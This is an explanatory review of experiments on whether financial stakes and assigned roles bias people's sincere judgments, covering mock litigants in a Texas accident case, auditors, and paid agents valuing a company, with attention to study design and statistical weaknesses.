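# Do financial stakes bias sincere judgment? The experiments and what they imply for AI company employees

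## Sincere bias, strategic distortion and how experiments tell them apart

A person has a conflict of interest when they owe someone an impartial judgment and have a stake in its result. An auditor owes investors an honest opinion of a company's accounts, and the company pays the auditor's fee. A surgeon who recommends an operation earns money by performing it. An engineer at an AI company may own shares in it when a journalist asks her whether its safety precautions are adequate. Each has a financial stake, meaning money they gain or lose depending on which conclusion someone reaches or acts on. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on such conflicts for decades. Much of that work concerns whether people believe their own judgments when those judgments lean toward their interests, a question that ordinary observation leaves open.

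A judgment skewed by a financial stake is a case of sincere bias if the speaker believes it, and of strategic distortion if the speaker knows better. The difference matters for remedies because the threat of prosecution can deter a liar but gives little guidance to someone who thinks he is already being fair. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, raise this objection to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which increased US criminal penalties for accounting fraud. They argue that penalties can correct only a bias that auditors know about. Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest to the person receiving the advice at least warns the listener in both cases, though a sincere adviser may see no need for the warning.

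Sincere bias is not unusual. *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest* (Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji, 2005) begins with a 1983 remark by the economist Herbert Simon. He observed that people who devote a large part of their lives to an activity come to value it more than they did before, and that it would be a mistake to attribute most of the resulting bias to dishonesty.

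### Three explanations, and what random assignment settles

Suppose a drug company's employees rate its newest drug more highly than outside doctors do. They may be lying, or they may have come to believe in the drug because their salaries depend on it. The difference may also come from selection, meaning that they applied for the job because they already thought well of the company's research. In that case, pay has not changed anyone's opinion.

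Comparing employees with outsiders cannot separate these explanations. Asking employees in strict confidence might expose the liars, but those whom the job converted and those who believed from the start would give the same honest answer. Adjusting statistically for education or earlier opinions helps only to the extent that the researcher measured the right things. The same problem arises in psychology experiments. In one, heavy coffee drinkers read an article that linked caffeine to disease and found its methods weaker than light drinkers did. They may have wanted the article to be wrong, or they may have started out with different beliefs about coffee. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, acknowledged this problem in a whole group of studies whose subjects were picked for their habits or attitudes, but added that the few researchers who tried to rule out prior beliefs got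 similar results.

Random assignment separates the effect of a stake from the leanings people already had. If a coin decides who has the stake, people who were already inclined to one side land on both sides about equally often, so a gap larger than chance would produce must come from the assignment. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) relied on this when they randomly assigned people to be plaintiff or defendant in a Texas accident case and gave both sides the same documents.

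When a coin flip makes someone the seller's adviser, it gives them a side and possibly a payment. A role effect is a shift in judgment that comes from being on one side, whether or not that side's success pays. To isolate the effect of money, the experimenter has to vary pay among people on the same side. Moore and colleagues did this by giving some agents a flat fee and others a share in the outcome, and found that the agents' private valuations followed their side, with no significant effect of pay. Random assignment removes selection from the experiment, but selection still happens in real companies. An experiment can therefore show that a stake can move opinion without showing how much of the opinion in a given workforce it accounts for.

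The coin doesn't help separate lying from belief. To do that, we need some idea of how a stake could change a belief.

### How a stake can change a belief

People usually cannot decide to believe something because it would benefit them, but they can still come to believe it. Kunda's account of how this happens, still the standard starting point, distinguishes two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, and tend to think harder and use the methods that seem most appropriate. People with a directional goal want a particular answer, and use the memories and rules of inference that seem most likely to produce it. Motivated reasoning usually means the second kind, in which people gather and weigh evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want. When they want to conclude that something that benefits them is fair, likely or true, the result is self-serving bias.

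In Kunda's account, a person with a directional goal still tries to be rational. He looks for a justification that would convince a neutral observer, but doesn't notice that he has searched only part of what he knows. His belief can therefore move only as far as he can find reasons for it. Kunda's evidence for this limit includes a 1959 experiment in which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith induced people to describe a dull task to someone else as enjoyable and exciting. Their own ratings of the task rose only to mild approval, from slightly below zero to 1.35 on a scale that ran up to 5. Similarly, the heavy coffee drinkers marked down the strong features of the caffeine study without denying that they were strong.

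The limit implies that a stake should matter most where the evidence is ambiguous. People tend to rate themselves above average on traits such as sensitivity, which they can define in their own favor. Kunda reports that this tendency weakens when an experimenter supplies a specific definition. Something similar seems to hold for money. *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) studied advisers who had an incentive to recommend one investment over another. Their advice stayed biased as long as they had even a minimal justification for it, but the bias disappeared when the experimenters removed every justification.

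Two parts of the theory are less secure. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) treat accuracy and directional goals as separate, so a person can care a great deal about being right and still want a certain answer. They list material gain among the possible triggers of motivated reasoning, but note a rival view that such specific goals work only insofar as they touch a person's identity. If that view is correct, owning shares in a company might bias a person less than feeling part of it. They also consider it an open problem how to distinguish motivated reasoning from other processes with the same result. An adviser who has just spent an hour arguing for a high price may lean high because those arguments come to mind first, even if he has no wish for a high price. Moore and colleagues take this explanation seriously. His bias is sincere in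 either case, so sincere bias is the wider category, and it is the one that experiments in this field can usually establish.

Asking people whether their stake has swayed them would reveal little, because people see bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, described eight well-known biases to 24 Stanford students and asked them to rate how strongly each applied to themselves and to the average American, on a scale from 1 to 9. The students gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. A second group also rated themselves less biased than their classmates, but by a smaller margin (5.05 against 5.85). These students did not rate themselves better on procrastination or fear of public speaking, which are hard to overlook in oneself. In a follow-up study, people who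 had rated themselves better than average read a description of how that tendency might have affected them, and insisted that their ratings were accurate.

Vanity partly explains why people think they are less biased than others, but Pronin (2007) gives two other reasons. People judge their own bias by introspection, which works poorly because bias mostly operates outside awareness. They also assume that they see reality as it is, so anyone who disagrees must be biased. Chugh and colleagues cite studies in which about 85 percent of participants considered themselves more objective than their average peer, and still did after learning about the illusion. Sincerely biased judges will therefore tend to deny their bias, as liars will for different reasons.

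### Four ways to tell a liar from a believer

Experimenters have instead looked for situations in which a liar and a believer would behave differently. The most direct method is to ask for a private judgment, an estimate that only the experimenter sees and that cannot influence the other party, and to offer an accuracy incentive, a payment for coming close to the right answer.

An invented example shows why this works. Ruth and Tom each advise the owner of a bakery who wants to sell it. The owner will pay each of them $10 for a public valuation of at least $130,000. Both read the same accounts and announce $130,000. The experimenter then asks each of them for a private estimate, which the owner will never see, and offers $3 if it falls within $10,000 of the value set by a neutral panel. Ruth read the accounts fairly and thinks the bakery is worth $100,000. Repeating the lie would probably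 cost her the $3, so she writes $100,000. Tom also wants the $3, but he has persuaded himself that $130,000 is right, so he writes $130,000. The bonus can be smaller than the fee because the private answer doesn't affect the fee.

Tom's figure alone proves little, since he may be bad at valuing bakeries. The experimenter therefore randomly assigns many advisers to sellers or buyers and compares the averages. Suppose sellers' advisers average $130,000 in public and $115,000 in private, while buyers' advisers average $70,000 in public and $85,000 in private. The gap between the two groups is $60,000 in public and $30,000 in private, so half of the public disagreement is strategic distortion and the other half is a difference in what the advisers believe.

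Moore and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one. They offered agents $3 if their private valuation of a company came within $3 million of the figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance, and they read agreement between public and private judgments as a sign that people believed what they had said. The inference is good but not conclusive. Ruth may dislike contradicting herself in front of the experimenter. If she gives her honest figure a 70 percent chance of winning and the inflated one 10 percent, honesty raises her expected bonus by only $1.80. If she would give up $2 to look consistent, she will repeat the inflated figure and appear to believe it. The bonus also rewards guessing the panel's opinion, which a participant may not share. And because the private report comes after the public one, even a sincere bias may come from having spoken for the client and wanting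 to stay consistent, rather than from the money.

The timing of the bonus also matters. Kunda reports that pressure to be accurate reduces bias if people feel it before they see the evidence, but has no effect if it comes afterwards. An experimenter can therefore remove the lies without changing people's beliefs by announcing the bonus after they have seen the evidence. Announcing it earlier may make them read more carefully, which would reduce the bias she wants to measure.

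A second method varies when people learn about their stake. An adviser who is lying needs to know his commission only when he gives the advice, so it should make no difference whether he learns of it before or after studying the options. If he believes his own biased advice, the timing should matter a lot, because a stake can bias his evaluation of the evidence only if he knows about it while evaluating. Gneezy and colleagues found that advisers who knew their incentive before they evaluated the investments were more likely to give biased advice than advisers who first evaluated them privately, and that early knowledge also affected their beliefs about the investments. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) likewise traces self-serving judgments of fairness in bargaining to selective evaluation of information, the process this comparison is suited to detect.

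Comparing advisers who learn of their stake before they see the evidence with advisers who learn of it afterward can understate or overstate sincere bias. Those who learn late can still selectively recall the evidence that favors their stake and come to believe the convenient conclusion, which narrows the gap between the groups. But if they have already reached a private verdict, they must contradict it outright to give convenient advice. Some people who would shade the truth when unsure will be unwilling to do that, which widens the gap even if nobody has deceived themselves. It therefore helps to measure beliefs as well as advice.

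The third method is to let people bet on their own judgment. Moore and colleagues let their agents exchange the $3 offer for one that paid $6 if the estimate came within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, half the earlier margin. The exchange is a good bargain on average for someone who has reported an honest best guess. If she thinks every value within the wider margin is equally likely, she has half the chance of twice the money and breaks even. If she thinks values near her guess are likelier than distant ones, as most people would, she comes out ahead. Someone who has repeated a lie expects the truth to be far from the stated number, so she has reason to decline.

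But a cautious believer may decline too, and accepting the bet is evidence only of conviction. In the third experiment by Moore and colleagues, 57 percent of agents took the bet, while 25 percent of all the agents' estimates were close enough to win it. The share of agents who chose correctly, by betting when they would win or declining when they would lose, was also 57 percent, which did not differ significantly from random betting. So a bet can help to show that a person is sincere, but it gives almost no evidence of whether a stake has biased their judgment unless the experimenter also compares people on opposite sides.

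Lastly, researchers can look at what people do with their own money outside the laboratory. A manager who praises her company's shares probably means it if she is putting her savings into them, and probably doesn't if she is selling. The sums can be far larger than the few dollars at stake in an experiment, and no one has to trust an experimenter's promise of confidentiality. But people also buy and sell for reasons that have little to do with their forecasts. An employee whose wages already depend on the company is prudent to hold other shares, however confident she is, and a person who buys a house at the top of the market may have needed somewhere to live. Buying also gives people a new stake, which may explain some of the confidence they show a year later. Finally, people aren't randomly assigned to jobs. If insiders invest alongside everyone else, that is good evidence that they aren't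 lying, but it doesn't show whether their work made them optimists or optimists took the work.

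## Litigants in a Texas accident case

A trial costs the two sides more in total than a settlement for the same amount, because both keep paying lawyers. Parties who agree about the likely verdict therefore have good reason to settle, and an estimated 95 percent of civil disputes are settled. In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993) asked why the remaining 5 percent reach trial. They attributed these trials partly to sincere bias, which leads each side to overrate its own case and reject offers it should accept.

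### The task and the first results

Autor (2006) describes the procedure step by step in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. In each pair, one person was randomly assigned to play a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 and the other to play the driver who had hit him. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and both knew that the other had the same pages. The facts were unclear enough that a judge could have awarded a great deal or nothing. Nobody had witnessed the collision, which happened at an intersection with poor sight lines. The driver admitted that he had been drinking earlier in the day, but the evidence conflicted on whether it had impaired him. The motorcyclist's claim for pain and suffering looked large compared with his medical records.

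The researchers told participants that a judge had already read the file and set an award. Before any bargaining, each participant guessed the award and named a settlement that would seem fair to a neutral third party. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus.

The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. The defendant started with $10, and each dollar stood for $10,000 of the case, so a $40,000 settlement moved $4 to the plaintiff. Every five minutes both sides submitted bids at the same time. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If they did not, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and the bargaining continued. If the sixth round also failed, the judge's award of $30,560 took effect. By then each side had paid $25,000 in fees, so the plaintiff kept $5,560 and the defendant lost $55,560.

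Stark and Milyavsky (2019), who later reran the case, report in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* that the "judge" was really an expert with litigation experience who had put a value on the file. This doesn't affect the finding, because the original researchers were comparing plaintiffs with defendants, not comparing either group with the truth.

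Stark and Milyavsky report that in the 1993 experiment, which had 80 undergraduates and 80 law students, plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than defendants did, and the settlement they considered fair was $17,709 higher. Each side also remembered more of the arguments that favored it. Pairs whose views were further apart bargained longer and failed to settle more often.

This last finding had another possible explanation. Combative people may both predict a big win and bargain hard, without the prediction causing the hard bargaining. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) addressed this by varying when participants learned their role. Some learned it before reading the case file. Others read the file, predicted the award and judged what was fair, and learned their role only just before bargaining. Both groups had the same money at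 stake, and random assignment spread the combative people evenly between them.

The late learners showed no self-serving bias in their predictions because they had no side when they made them. They then settled more readily, and learning which side they were on did not lead them to reinterpret the file. Autor's notes add that the order of events no longer seemed to affect settlement once the researchers allowed for differences in what the two sides believed. The stake apparently biased people while they were reading, as it did the advisers of Gneezy and colleagues who knew their commission before they judged the investments. As in that experiment, some people may also have been unwilling to contradict an estimate they had already given.

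### How much disagreement a settlement can survive

In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff ran the task again with 98 business students. Among the pairs who received no special instructions, the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by $21,783 on average, and 35 percent of those pairs never settled. The payoffs imply that the gap still left room for a settlement.

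Before either side has paid any fees, a plaintiff who expects the judge to award P expects to net P − $25,000 from a trial, so she should prefer any immediate settlement above that. A defendant who expects an award of D expects a trial to cost him D + $25,000, so he should prefer any immediate settlement below that. If both expect the true figure of $30,560, both should prefer any immediate settlement between $5,560 and $55,560 to a trial, a range $50,000 wide. The range shrinks by a dollar for each dollar by which the plaintiff's prediction exceeds the defendant's, so it disappears only when the gap reaches $50,000.

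When the two predictions differ by $21,783, the range of settlements that both sides should accept is still $28,217 wide. If the predictions are equally far above and below the real award, the plaintiff expects about $41,450, the defendant expects about $19,670, and both should accept anything between $16,450 and $44,670. The predictions of the ten pairs in the whole experiment who failed to settle differed by $41,800 on average, but even that left a range of about $8,200.

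The settlement range narrows as they negotiate. Neither side can recover fees it has already paid, so each failed round takes $5,000 off what each can still save by settling. In the sixth round, a settlement saves nothing. The table gives the width of the range in each round for three gaps, which are the averages among pairs who settled ($6,562), pairs without special instructions, and pairs who failed to settle.

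| Round | Fees each side can still save | Gap of $6,562 | Gap of $21,783 | Gap of $41,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,000 | $43,438 | $28,217 | $8,200 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $33,438 | $18,217 | none |
| 3 | $15,000 | $23,438 | $8,217 | none |
| 4 | $10,000 | $13,438 | none | none |
| 5 | $5,000 | $3,438 | none | none |
| 6 | $0 | none | none | none |

A disagreement about the verdict thus cuts down the time in which a deal makes sense. A pair with the average gap has three rounds, and a pair like the typical failed one has a single round. (The calculation assumes that people care only about their average payoff. Anyone who dislikes the gamble of a trial has somewhat more room.)

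Despite the averages, many pairs could still have had no room for a deal even at the start. The standard error that Babcock and colleagues report implies that gaps among the uninstructed pairs had a standard deviation of about $20,000. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about 8 percent of pairs, or two in 26, would have had gaps above $50,000, but nine of the 26 failed to settle. So biased predictions alone probably don't explain most of the failures, and something else must have kept those pairs from settling while a deal was still possible.

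Ordinary bargaining tactics are one possible explanation. A plaintiff who would accept $16,450 has no reason to bid it in the first round if she thinks the defendant might pay $40,000. The defendant has the same reason to start low. Both then spend a round or two posturing, which prevents a settlement when their expectations are very different but not when they are similar.

Disagreement about fairness can also prevent a settlement. Stark and Milyavsky point out that in the 1993 experiment, the gap between the settlements the two sides considered fair predicted failure to settle better than the gap between their predictions of the award did. People can honestly disagree about what is fair because there is more than one standard. Babcock and colleagues cite an experiment by David Messick and Keith Sentis, who told participants that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and asked what someone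 who had worked ten hours should get. Participants cast as the ten-hour worker said $35.24 on average, almost exactly the same hourly rate. Those cast as the seven-hour worker said $30.29, about midway between equal hourly pay and equal total pay. A litigant who has adopted the standard that suits him may refuse a profitable offer because he finds it insulting. Loewenstein told Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* that people will often take a loss rather than accept a payoff they consider unfair.

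Actual litigants have other motives too. A company that expects many similar claims may refuse to pay one for fear of setting a precedent, and a lawyer's interests may differ from the client's. The review *Negotiation Impasses* (2022) notes that one side may want a deal more than the other even when there is room for one. It also finds that the tasks researchers use to study impasse steer negotiators toward agreement, so failure rates in experiments like these may not reliably predict those in actual disputes.

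### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Babcock and colleagues wanted a remedy that courts could use. Courts couldn't wait to tell litigants their role, because an accident victim knows from the start that he is the victim. In an earlier experiment, the researchers had warned disputants about the bias, but neither the size of the bias nor the settlement rate changed. The disputants expected the other side to be biased and seemed to think they were immune themselves, much like the students in the research on the bias blind spot.

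The 1997 experiment tried a more laborious method. After reading the file, half the participants read a note saying that disputants often overlook the weak points in their own case and are then surprised by the judge. The note asked them to list the weak points in their own case. The other side did not see the list.

The gap in predictions was $4,676 among the 23 pairs who made the lists and $21,783 among the 26 pairs who did not. Of the pairs who made the lists, 4 percent failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the others. The pairs with lists also settled faster, in an average of 2.39 rounds rather than 4.08, and their legal fees were lower, at $13,478 per pair rather than $27,308.

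These differences are large, but the experiment was small. The failure rates reflect one pair that failed to settle in one group and nine in the other. The $4,676 gap has a standard error of $6,091, so the data are compatible with no bias and also with a remaining gap of around $16,000, which is more than the whole gap in 1993. It is also unclear what the lists did. Among the pairs who made them, the size of the gap was no longer related to how long the bargaining took. Babcock and colleagues see this as a second benefit of the remedy. It could also mean that thinking about their weak points made people more willing to compromise, whatever they predicted.

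Stark and Milyavsky, who have the original materials, print a longer version of the note than the 1997 article does. The note told participants that plaintiffs in this case typically gave figures $20,000 higher than defendants did, and that pairs who disagreed widely were much less likely to settle. Students who read that could guess what the experimenters hoped to see. Stark and Milyavsky removed one sentence from the note because they thought it too suggestive. A plain warning had failed earlier, which suggests that information alone was not enough, but the experiment cannot show whether writing the list would have had the same effect without this note.

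They then gave the revised note to half of 468 law students at twelve American law schools. They asked the students to act as counsel for one side, raised the sums by 50% to allow for inflation, and offered gift cards of $50 or $100 to the ten people whose predictions came closest to the award. They also reworded the fairness question, which had referred to a neutral third party, to ask what settlement the student personally considered fair "irrespective of the judge's award".

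| What counsel for the plaintiff answered above counsel for the defendant | No list | List of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted award | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

Listing weaknesses removed the gap in the students' predictions, but that gap was modest to begin with and only marginally significant. The gap in what they considered fair hardly changed. Carelessness does not explain this result, because the students usually listed several sensible weaknesses. People can apparently learn to predict a judge's view with less bias without changing their minds about what the other side deserves. If the fairness gap is the better predictor of failed bargaining, as it was in 1993, listing weaknesses may not reduce the part of the bias that matters most for settlement. This is a guess, because Stark and Milyavsky did not study bargaining. They suggest that asking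 people to describe the dispute as their opponent sees it might do more to reduce the fairness gap.

Students who strongly prefer definite answers to ambiguity, as measured by a 42-item questionnaire, leaned further toward their own side. Only the 14 percent with the highest scores showed a significant bias in their predictions. The note worked about as well for them as for everyone else.

### A replication, a larger prize and advocates with nothing to gain

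Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role before reading the file again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller than in the original. Hippel and Hoeppner's Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses account for the data, mostly supported the hypothesis of no effect. They nevertheless call the replication successful.

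The two verdicts can be partly reconciled. Suppose that an original study finds a difference of 20 percentage points and a replication finds 4. A test that compares "no difference" with "a difference like the original one" will favor no difference, because 4 is closer to 0 than to 20, even though the true difference may not be zero. Hippel and Hoeppner attribute the result to the smaller effect. Still, "successful" is generous, because the replication found an effect in the same direction as the 1995 study but not of the same size. This is also a reason for caution about the dramatic figures in the small 1997 experiment.

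They also report that participants' tendency to weigh the legal arguments in their own favor fully explained the effect of knowing one's role. This fits the idea that bias enters through how people read the evidence. The estimate would be less convincing if they kept the original sequence, in which participants rated the arguments after bargaining, because a negotiation that went badly could itself make people think better of their own arguments.

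In the Texas task, an accurate prediction earned at most $1 while the bargaining was over $10. Engel and Glöckner (2012) object in *Role-Induced Bias in Court* that this is weak encouragement to be honest or careful, and they removed the competing payoff. In their first experiment, 149 students in Bonn imagined being interns for the prosecution or the defense in the case of an employee accused of robbing the company safe. Each spent 20 minutes sketching a pleading. Afterward, they had to say how a real court had decided, and a correct answer earned €5. Four German judges had read the case for the experiment, and three of them would have convicted. Nobody earned anything by favoring a side, yet "prosecutors" predicted a conviction more often than "defenders" by 14 percentage points and put the probability of guilt 16 points higher.

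A second experiment raised the prize to €100, and the bias remained. With that much money at stake, it is hard to believe the students were misreporting their views. These experiments do not show that money can never make people fairer, because in the first one, at least, the students heard of the prize only after they had written their pleadings. Kunda's evidence suggests that was too late for it to have much effect.

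Engel and Glöckner propose that the role has a lasting effect because the bias is a by-product of making a case. In their account, a person who has to build a story from mixed evidence gives more weight to the evidence that fits it and less to the rest. Because of this reweighting, the person still favors the story even after the reason for telling it is gone.

The plaintiffs in the Texas experiments had both a side and a financial stake, so any bias they showed may not have come from the money alone. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann 2020) found that arguing for a side is enough to produce a bias. It studied 391 students in Spamann's own corporate law classes. In groups of three, two students argued opposite sides of an insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court, and the third acted as the justice. Afterward they all predicted anonymously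 who would win. More than half of those who had argued for the government expected it to win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it. The justices fell in between. In most semesters the students had known their role for no more than 40 minutes, and no payment depended on the outcome or on the prediction.

In two semesters, Spamann showed half the students a message before they answered, reminding them that they had been advocates and were now giving the opinion of a "neutral, sober observer". The message had no detectable effect. Together with the failed warning in the Texas case, this is fairly strong evidence that asking people to be objective does not make them objective.

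It is harder to tell from these studies whether money adds to the effect of the role. In Stark and Milyavsky's study, students acted as lawyers and gained nothing from a high or low award. Their predictions were less biased than those of the students who had played the litigants. The gap was 0.24 standard deviations of individual answers, compared with 0.42 in 1993 and 0.76 in 1997. For fair settlements, it was about the same as in 1993 (0.49 against 0.53). A stake in the result may have increased the bias in the litigants' predictions. But the later study also differed in its questions, its prizes and its setting (students did it as homework), and any of these could explain the difference.

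### Lawyers and school boards

So far, the remedy has not helped practicing lawyers, the people it would need to help. Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) asked lawyers with pending cases to name the minimum result they hoped for and estimate their chance of achieving it. The lawyers were overconfident, and thinking about the weaknesses of their cases did not correct this. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggested that people who have invested more in a real case may be harder to sway than students with an imaginary one. However, lawyers choose their cases and may take those they already believe in, so selection could explain part of their bias toward their own clients.

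A study of about 2,000 California trials, led by Randall Kiser, found that plaintiffs had turned down a settlement offer better than their result in court in 61 percent of cases, and defendants had done so in 24 percent. The defendants' mistakes cost far more, averaging $1.14 million compared with $43,100 for plaintiffs. This doesn't prove bias in any one case, because a sound bet can lose. The sample also includes only disputes that did not settle, so it would overrepresent the most optimistic litigants.

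The field evidence closest to the experiments comes from teachers' pay negotiations in Pennsylvania. Babcock and Loewenstein review a survey that they and Xianghong Wang conducted among school board presidents and the heads of teachers' unions. Both sides argue from what comparable districts pay, so the researchers asked each which districts it considered comparable. The choice matters because teachers look underpaid next to richer districts and fairly paid next to poorer ones. Each side's choices favored its own position, and the disagreement was linked to strikes.

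In the survey, the stakes were people's actual salaries and budgets, and the respondents bargained for a living, which answers the objection that the bias is limited to students playing for a few dollars. But the respondents were not randomly assigned to sides. Autor notes that officials may have given the researchers the same strategic answers they give each other, and that a third factor, such as a long history of bad relations in a district, could produce both one-sided comparisons and strikes. People who become union leaders may also have thought teachers were underpaid before they had any role to defend. The survey shows that the pattern from the Texas case also appears in negotiations where it can lead to a strike, but only the experiments give reason to think that being on one side causes it.

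## Auditors asked to judge a client's accounts

Unlike a lawyer, an auditor is not supposed to take the client's side. US law requires publicly traded companies to have an outside auditor check their financial reports against generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Yet the company chooses the auditor and can switch to another the next year. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued that even honest auditors cannot be impartial under this arrangement. Moore and colleagues tested part of that claim on working auditors in the first of three experiments they published in 2010.

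### Hired by the company or by an investor

The 139 auditors all worked for one of the Big Four, the largest US accounting firms, and had five years' experience on average. Each read five invented cases that US accounting rules (GAAP) did not clearly settle. In one, a company pays $200 million for a football team that has $10 million in assets and $22 million in debts. The team loses about $5 million a year, and some board members doubt that it will ever earn anything. The company records $212 million of goodwill, an asset equal to the price paid minus the team's assets net of its debts. The auditors said whether they accepted this treatment and what figure they thought was right.

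Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor. The others read that an outside investor, such as a mutual fund, had hired them to examine the same accounts. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor (p = .037). Each auditor judged five cases, so the difference amounts to about two extra approvals for every five auditors. Neither age nor experience affected the answers.

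The auditors' own figures also favored the company when it was their client, but the statistics reported for this difference are inconsistent. Moore and colleagues give F(1,125) = 4.07 with p = .081, where F compares the difference between the groups with the variation within them. An F of 4.07 would give a p of about .046, which would be significant. The reported averages and standard deviations imply an F of roughly 3.4, so the p-value is probably more accurate than the reported F, and the difference falls short of significance, as Moore and colleagues say.

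The eight-point gap in approvals is hard to interpret. In the investor's version of the football case, the auditors had to recommend whether the company was a good investment, which may reasonably call for more strictness than just deciding whether the accounts are within the rules. There was also no neutral group, so the gap could come from leniency toward the company, severity on behalf of the investor, or both. And because the cases were hypothetical and nobody earned anything for accuracy, the experiment cannot separate what the auditors believed from what they thought an auditor in that position would say.

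The circumstances probably made the gap smaller, if anything. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The participants had recently joined their firm from Arthur Andersen, which had closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and several worried that Andersen's fate would reflect badly on them. They rejected nearly three quarters of the accounting they saw, whereas real auditors endorse the great majority of their clients' reports. People this wary would presumably have tried hard not to favor a client. But nine of them asked the researchers to discard their answers after handing them in, and the gap is small enough that those answers could have widened or narrowed it noticeably.

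### Three ways to pay an agent

Auditors depend on their clients for money and also work beside them, sometimes for years. To find out which of these matters, Moore and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with people who were not auditors. They recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same report on E-Settle, an invented company that resolved disputes over the internet. The buyer and seller first stated publicly what the company was worth. Each agent then endorsed their principal's figure or suggested a revision, and named the most the buyer should pay and the least the seller should accept. After receiving this advice, the buyer and seller negotiated a price.

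The agents worked under one of three pay schemes:

- A fixed fee of $9, whatever they said and whatever price resulted.
- Pay for performance, with a base of $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million of the price above zero (for the seller's agent) or below $30 million (for the buyer's agent). At a price of $14 million, the seller's agent would earn $10 and the buyer's agent $11.
- Future business, with a base of $3 plus anything from $0 to $10 that the principal chose to award after the negotiation. The award cost the principal nothing. It imitated the position of an auditor who hopes the client will hire her again.

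Pay seems to have affected the agents' public behavior. About half of those on a fixed fee or on commission endorsed their principal's figure unchanged, but only 17 percent of those hoping for future business did. The rest of that group offered revisions, perhaps to look useful, and two thirds of the revisions pushed the principal toward a more extreme price. The evidence is weaker than the article implies, because χ²(2) = 4.89 is reported as significant at the 5 percent level, but the threshold with two degrees of freedom is 5.99.

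The agents also gave the experimenter a private valuation, and earned the $3 bonus if it was close to the experts' $14 million. On average, the seller's agents valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyer's agents at $9.8 million. (The article says that the seller's agents were $2.9 million above the experts, but its own averages give $3.6 million.) Part of the gap could come from the valuations their principals had already announced, since people's estimates tend to drift toward numbers they have just seen. But the gap remained significant when the researchers controlled for those announcements.

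If money was biasing the agents, the gap between the sellers' agents and the buyers' agents should have been wider under the schemes that rewarded a favorable price or a satisfied principal. Moore and colleagues found no significant sign of this. Agents on a fixed fee also favored their own side, though they gained nothing by it and stood to lose the bonus. The researchers concluded that being accountable to someone with a known preference had influenced private beliefs more than money had.

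The conclusion about the role is well supported, because it rests on a comparison of 28 agents with 28 others and the difference is large. The conclusion about money is much less secure, because two sides and three pay schemes divide the 56 agents into six cells of about nine. The agents' valuations had a standard deviation of roughly $6 million, so the estimated change in the gap between the two sides from one pay scheme to another has a standard error of about $4 million. The experiment would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of pay only if pay had widened the gap by nearly $12 million, which is more than the whole gap. If commissions had doubled the gap from $5 million to $10 million, the experiment would have missed the effect almost four times in five.

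The sums were also small. An agent on commission needed to move the price by $6 million to earn as much as the accuracy bonus. An audit partner whose career depends on one large account has more at stake, and a commission shifted the beliefs of the advisers Gneezy and colleagues studied. The experiment therefore shows that a role can bias private judgment on its own, but not that pay has no effect.

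Moore and colleagues suggest a reason why money might matter less than expected. Someone who argued for a high price because she was paid to can explain her behavior to herself without changing her mind. Someone who did it out of loyalty lacks that explanation, so she may resolve the inconsistency by coming to believe what she said. If that is right, pay could give people a reason to want a conclusion while also making them less likely to believe their own advocacy. These effects might cancel, in which case an experiment would find no difference even though both were present.

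### Getting to know the client

The third experiment used the same company and another 112 people, but paid every agent the fixed $9 and varied how well the agents knew their principals. Some agents never met them and dealt only with the experimenter. Others sat next to them but only exchanged paperwork. A third group spent a few minutes talking with their principals about home towns, families and hobbies before starting work.

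Closeness did not significantly affect the private valuations, and the gap between the two sides appeared again. The agents who never met their principals leaned less, by $1.4 million on average compared with $3.5 million for everyone else, but this difference could easily be chance (p = .11). This experiment also had about nine agents per cell. A few minutes of small talk is a poor substitute for years of working in a client's offices, so the result is weak evidence on whether long relationships compromise auditors.

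The table compares the agents' public advice, their private figures, and how far they thought their role had moved those private figures. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Seller's agents | Buyer's agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Most the buyer should pay | 20.00 | 12.60 | 7.40 |
| Least the seller should accept | 16.20 | 9.40 | 6.80 |
| Private valuation | 17.60 | 9.84 | 7.76 |
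| Shift the agents attributed to their role | +0.89 | −0.13 | 1.02 |
| **Third experiment** | | | |
| Most the buyer should pay | 21.36 | 12.20 | 9.16 |
| Least the seller should accept | 14.86 | 9.24 | 5.62 |
| Private valuation | 16.49 | 11.27 | 5.22 |
| Shift the agents attributed to their role | +1.14 | −0.61 | 1.75 |

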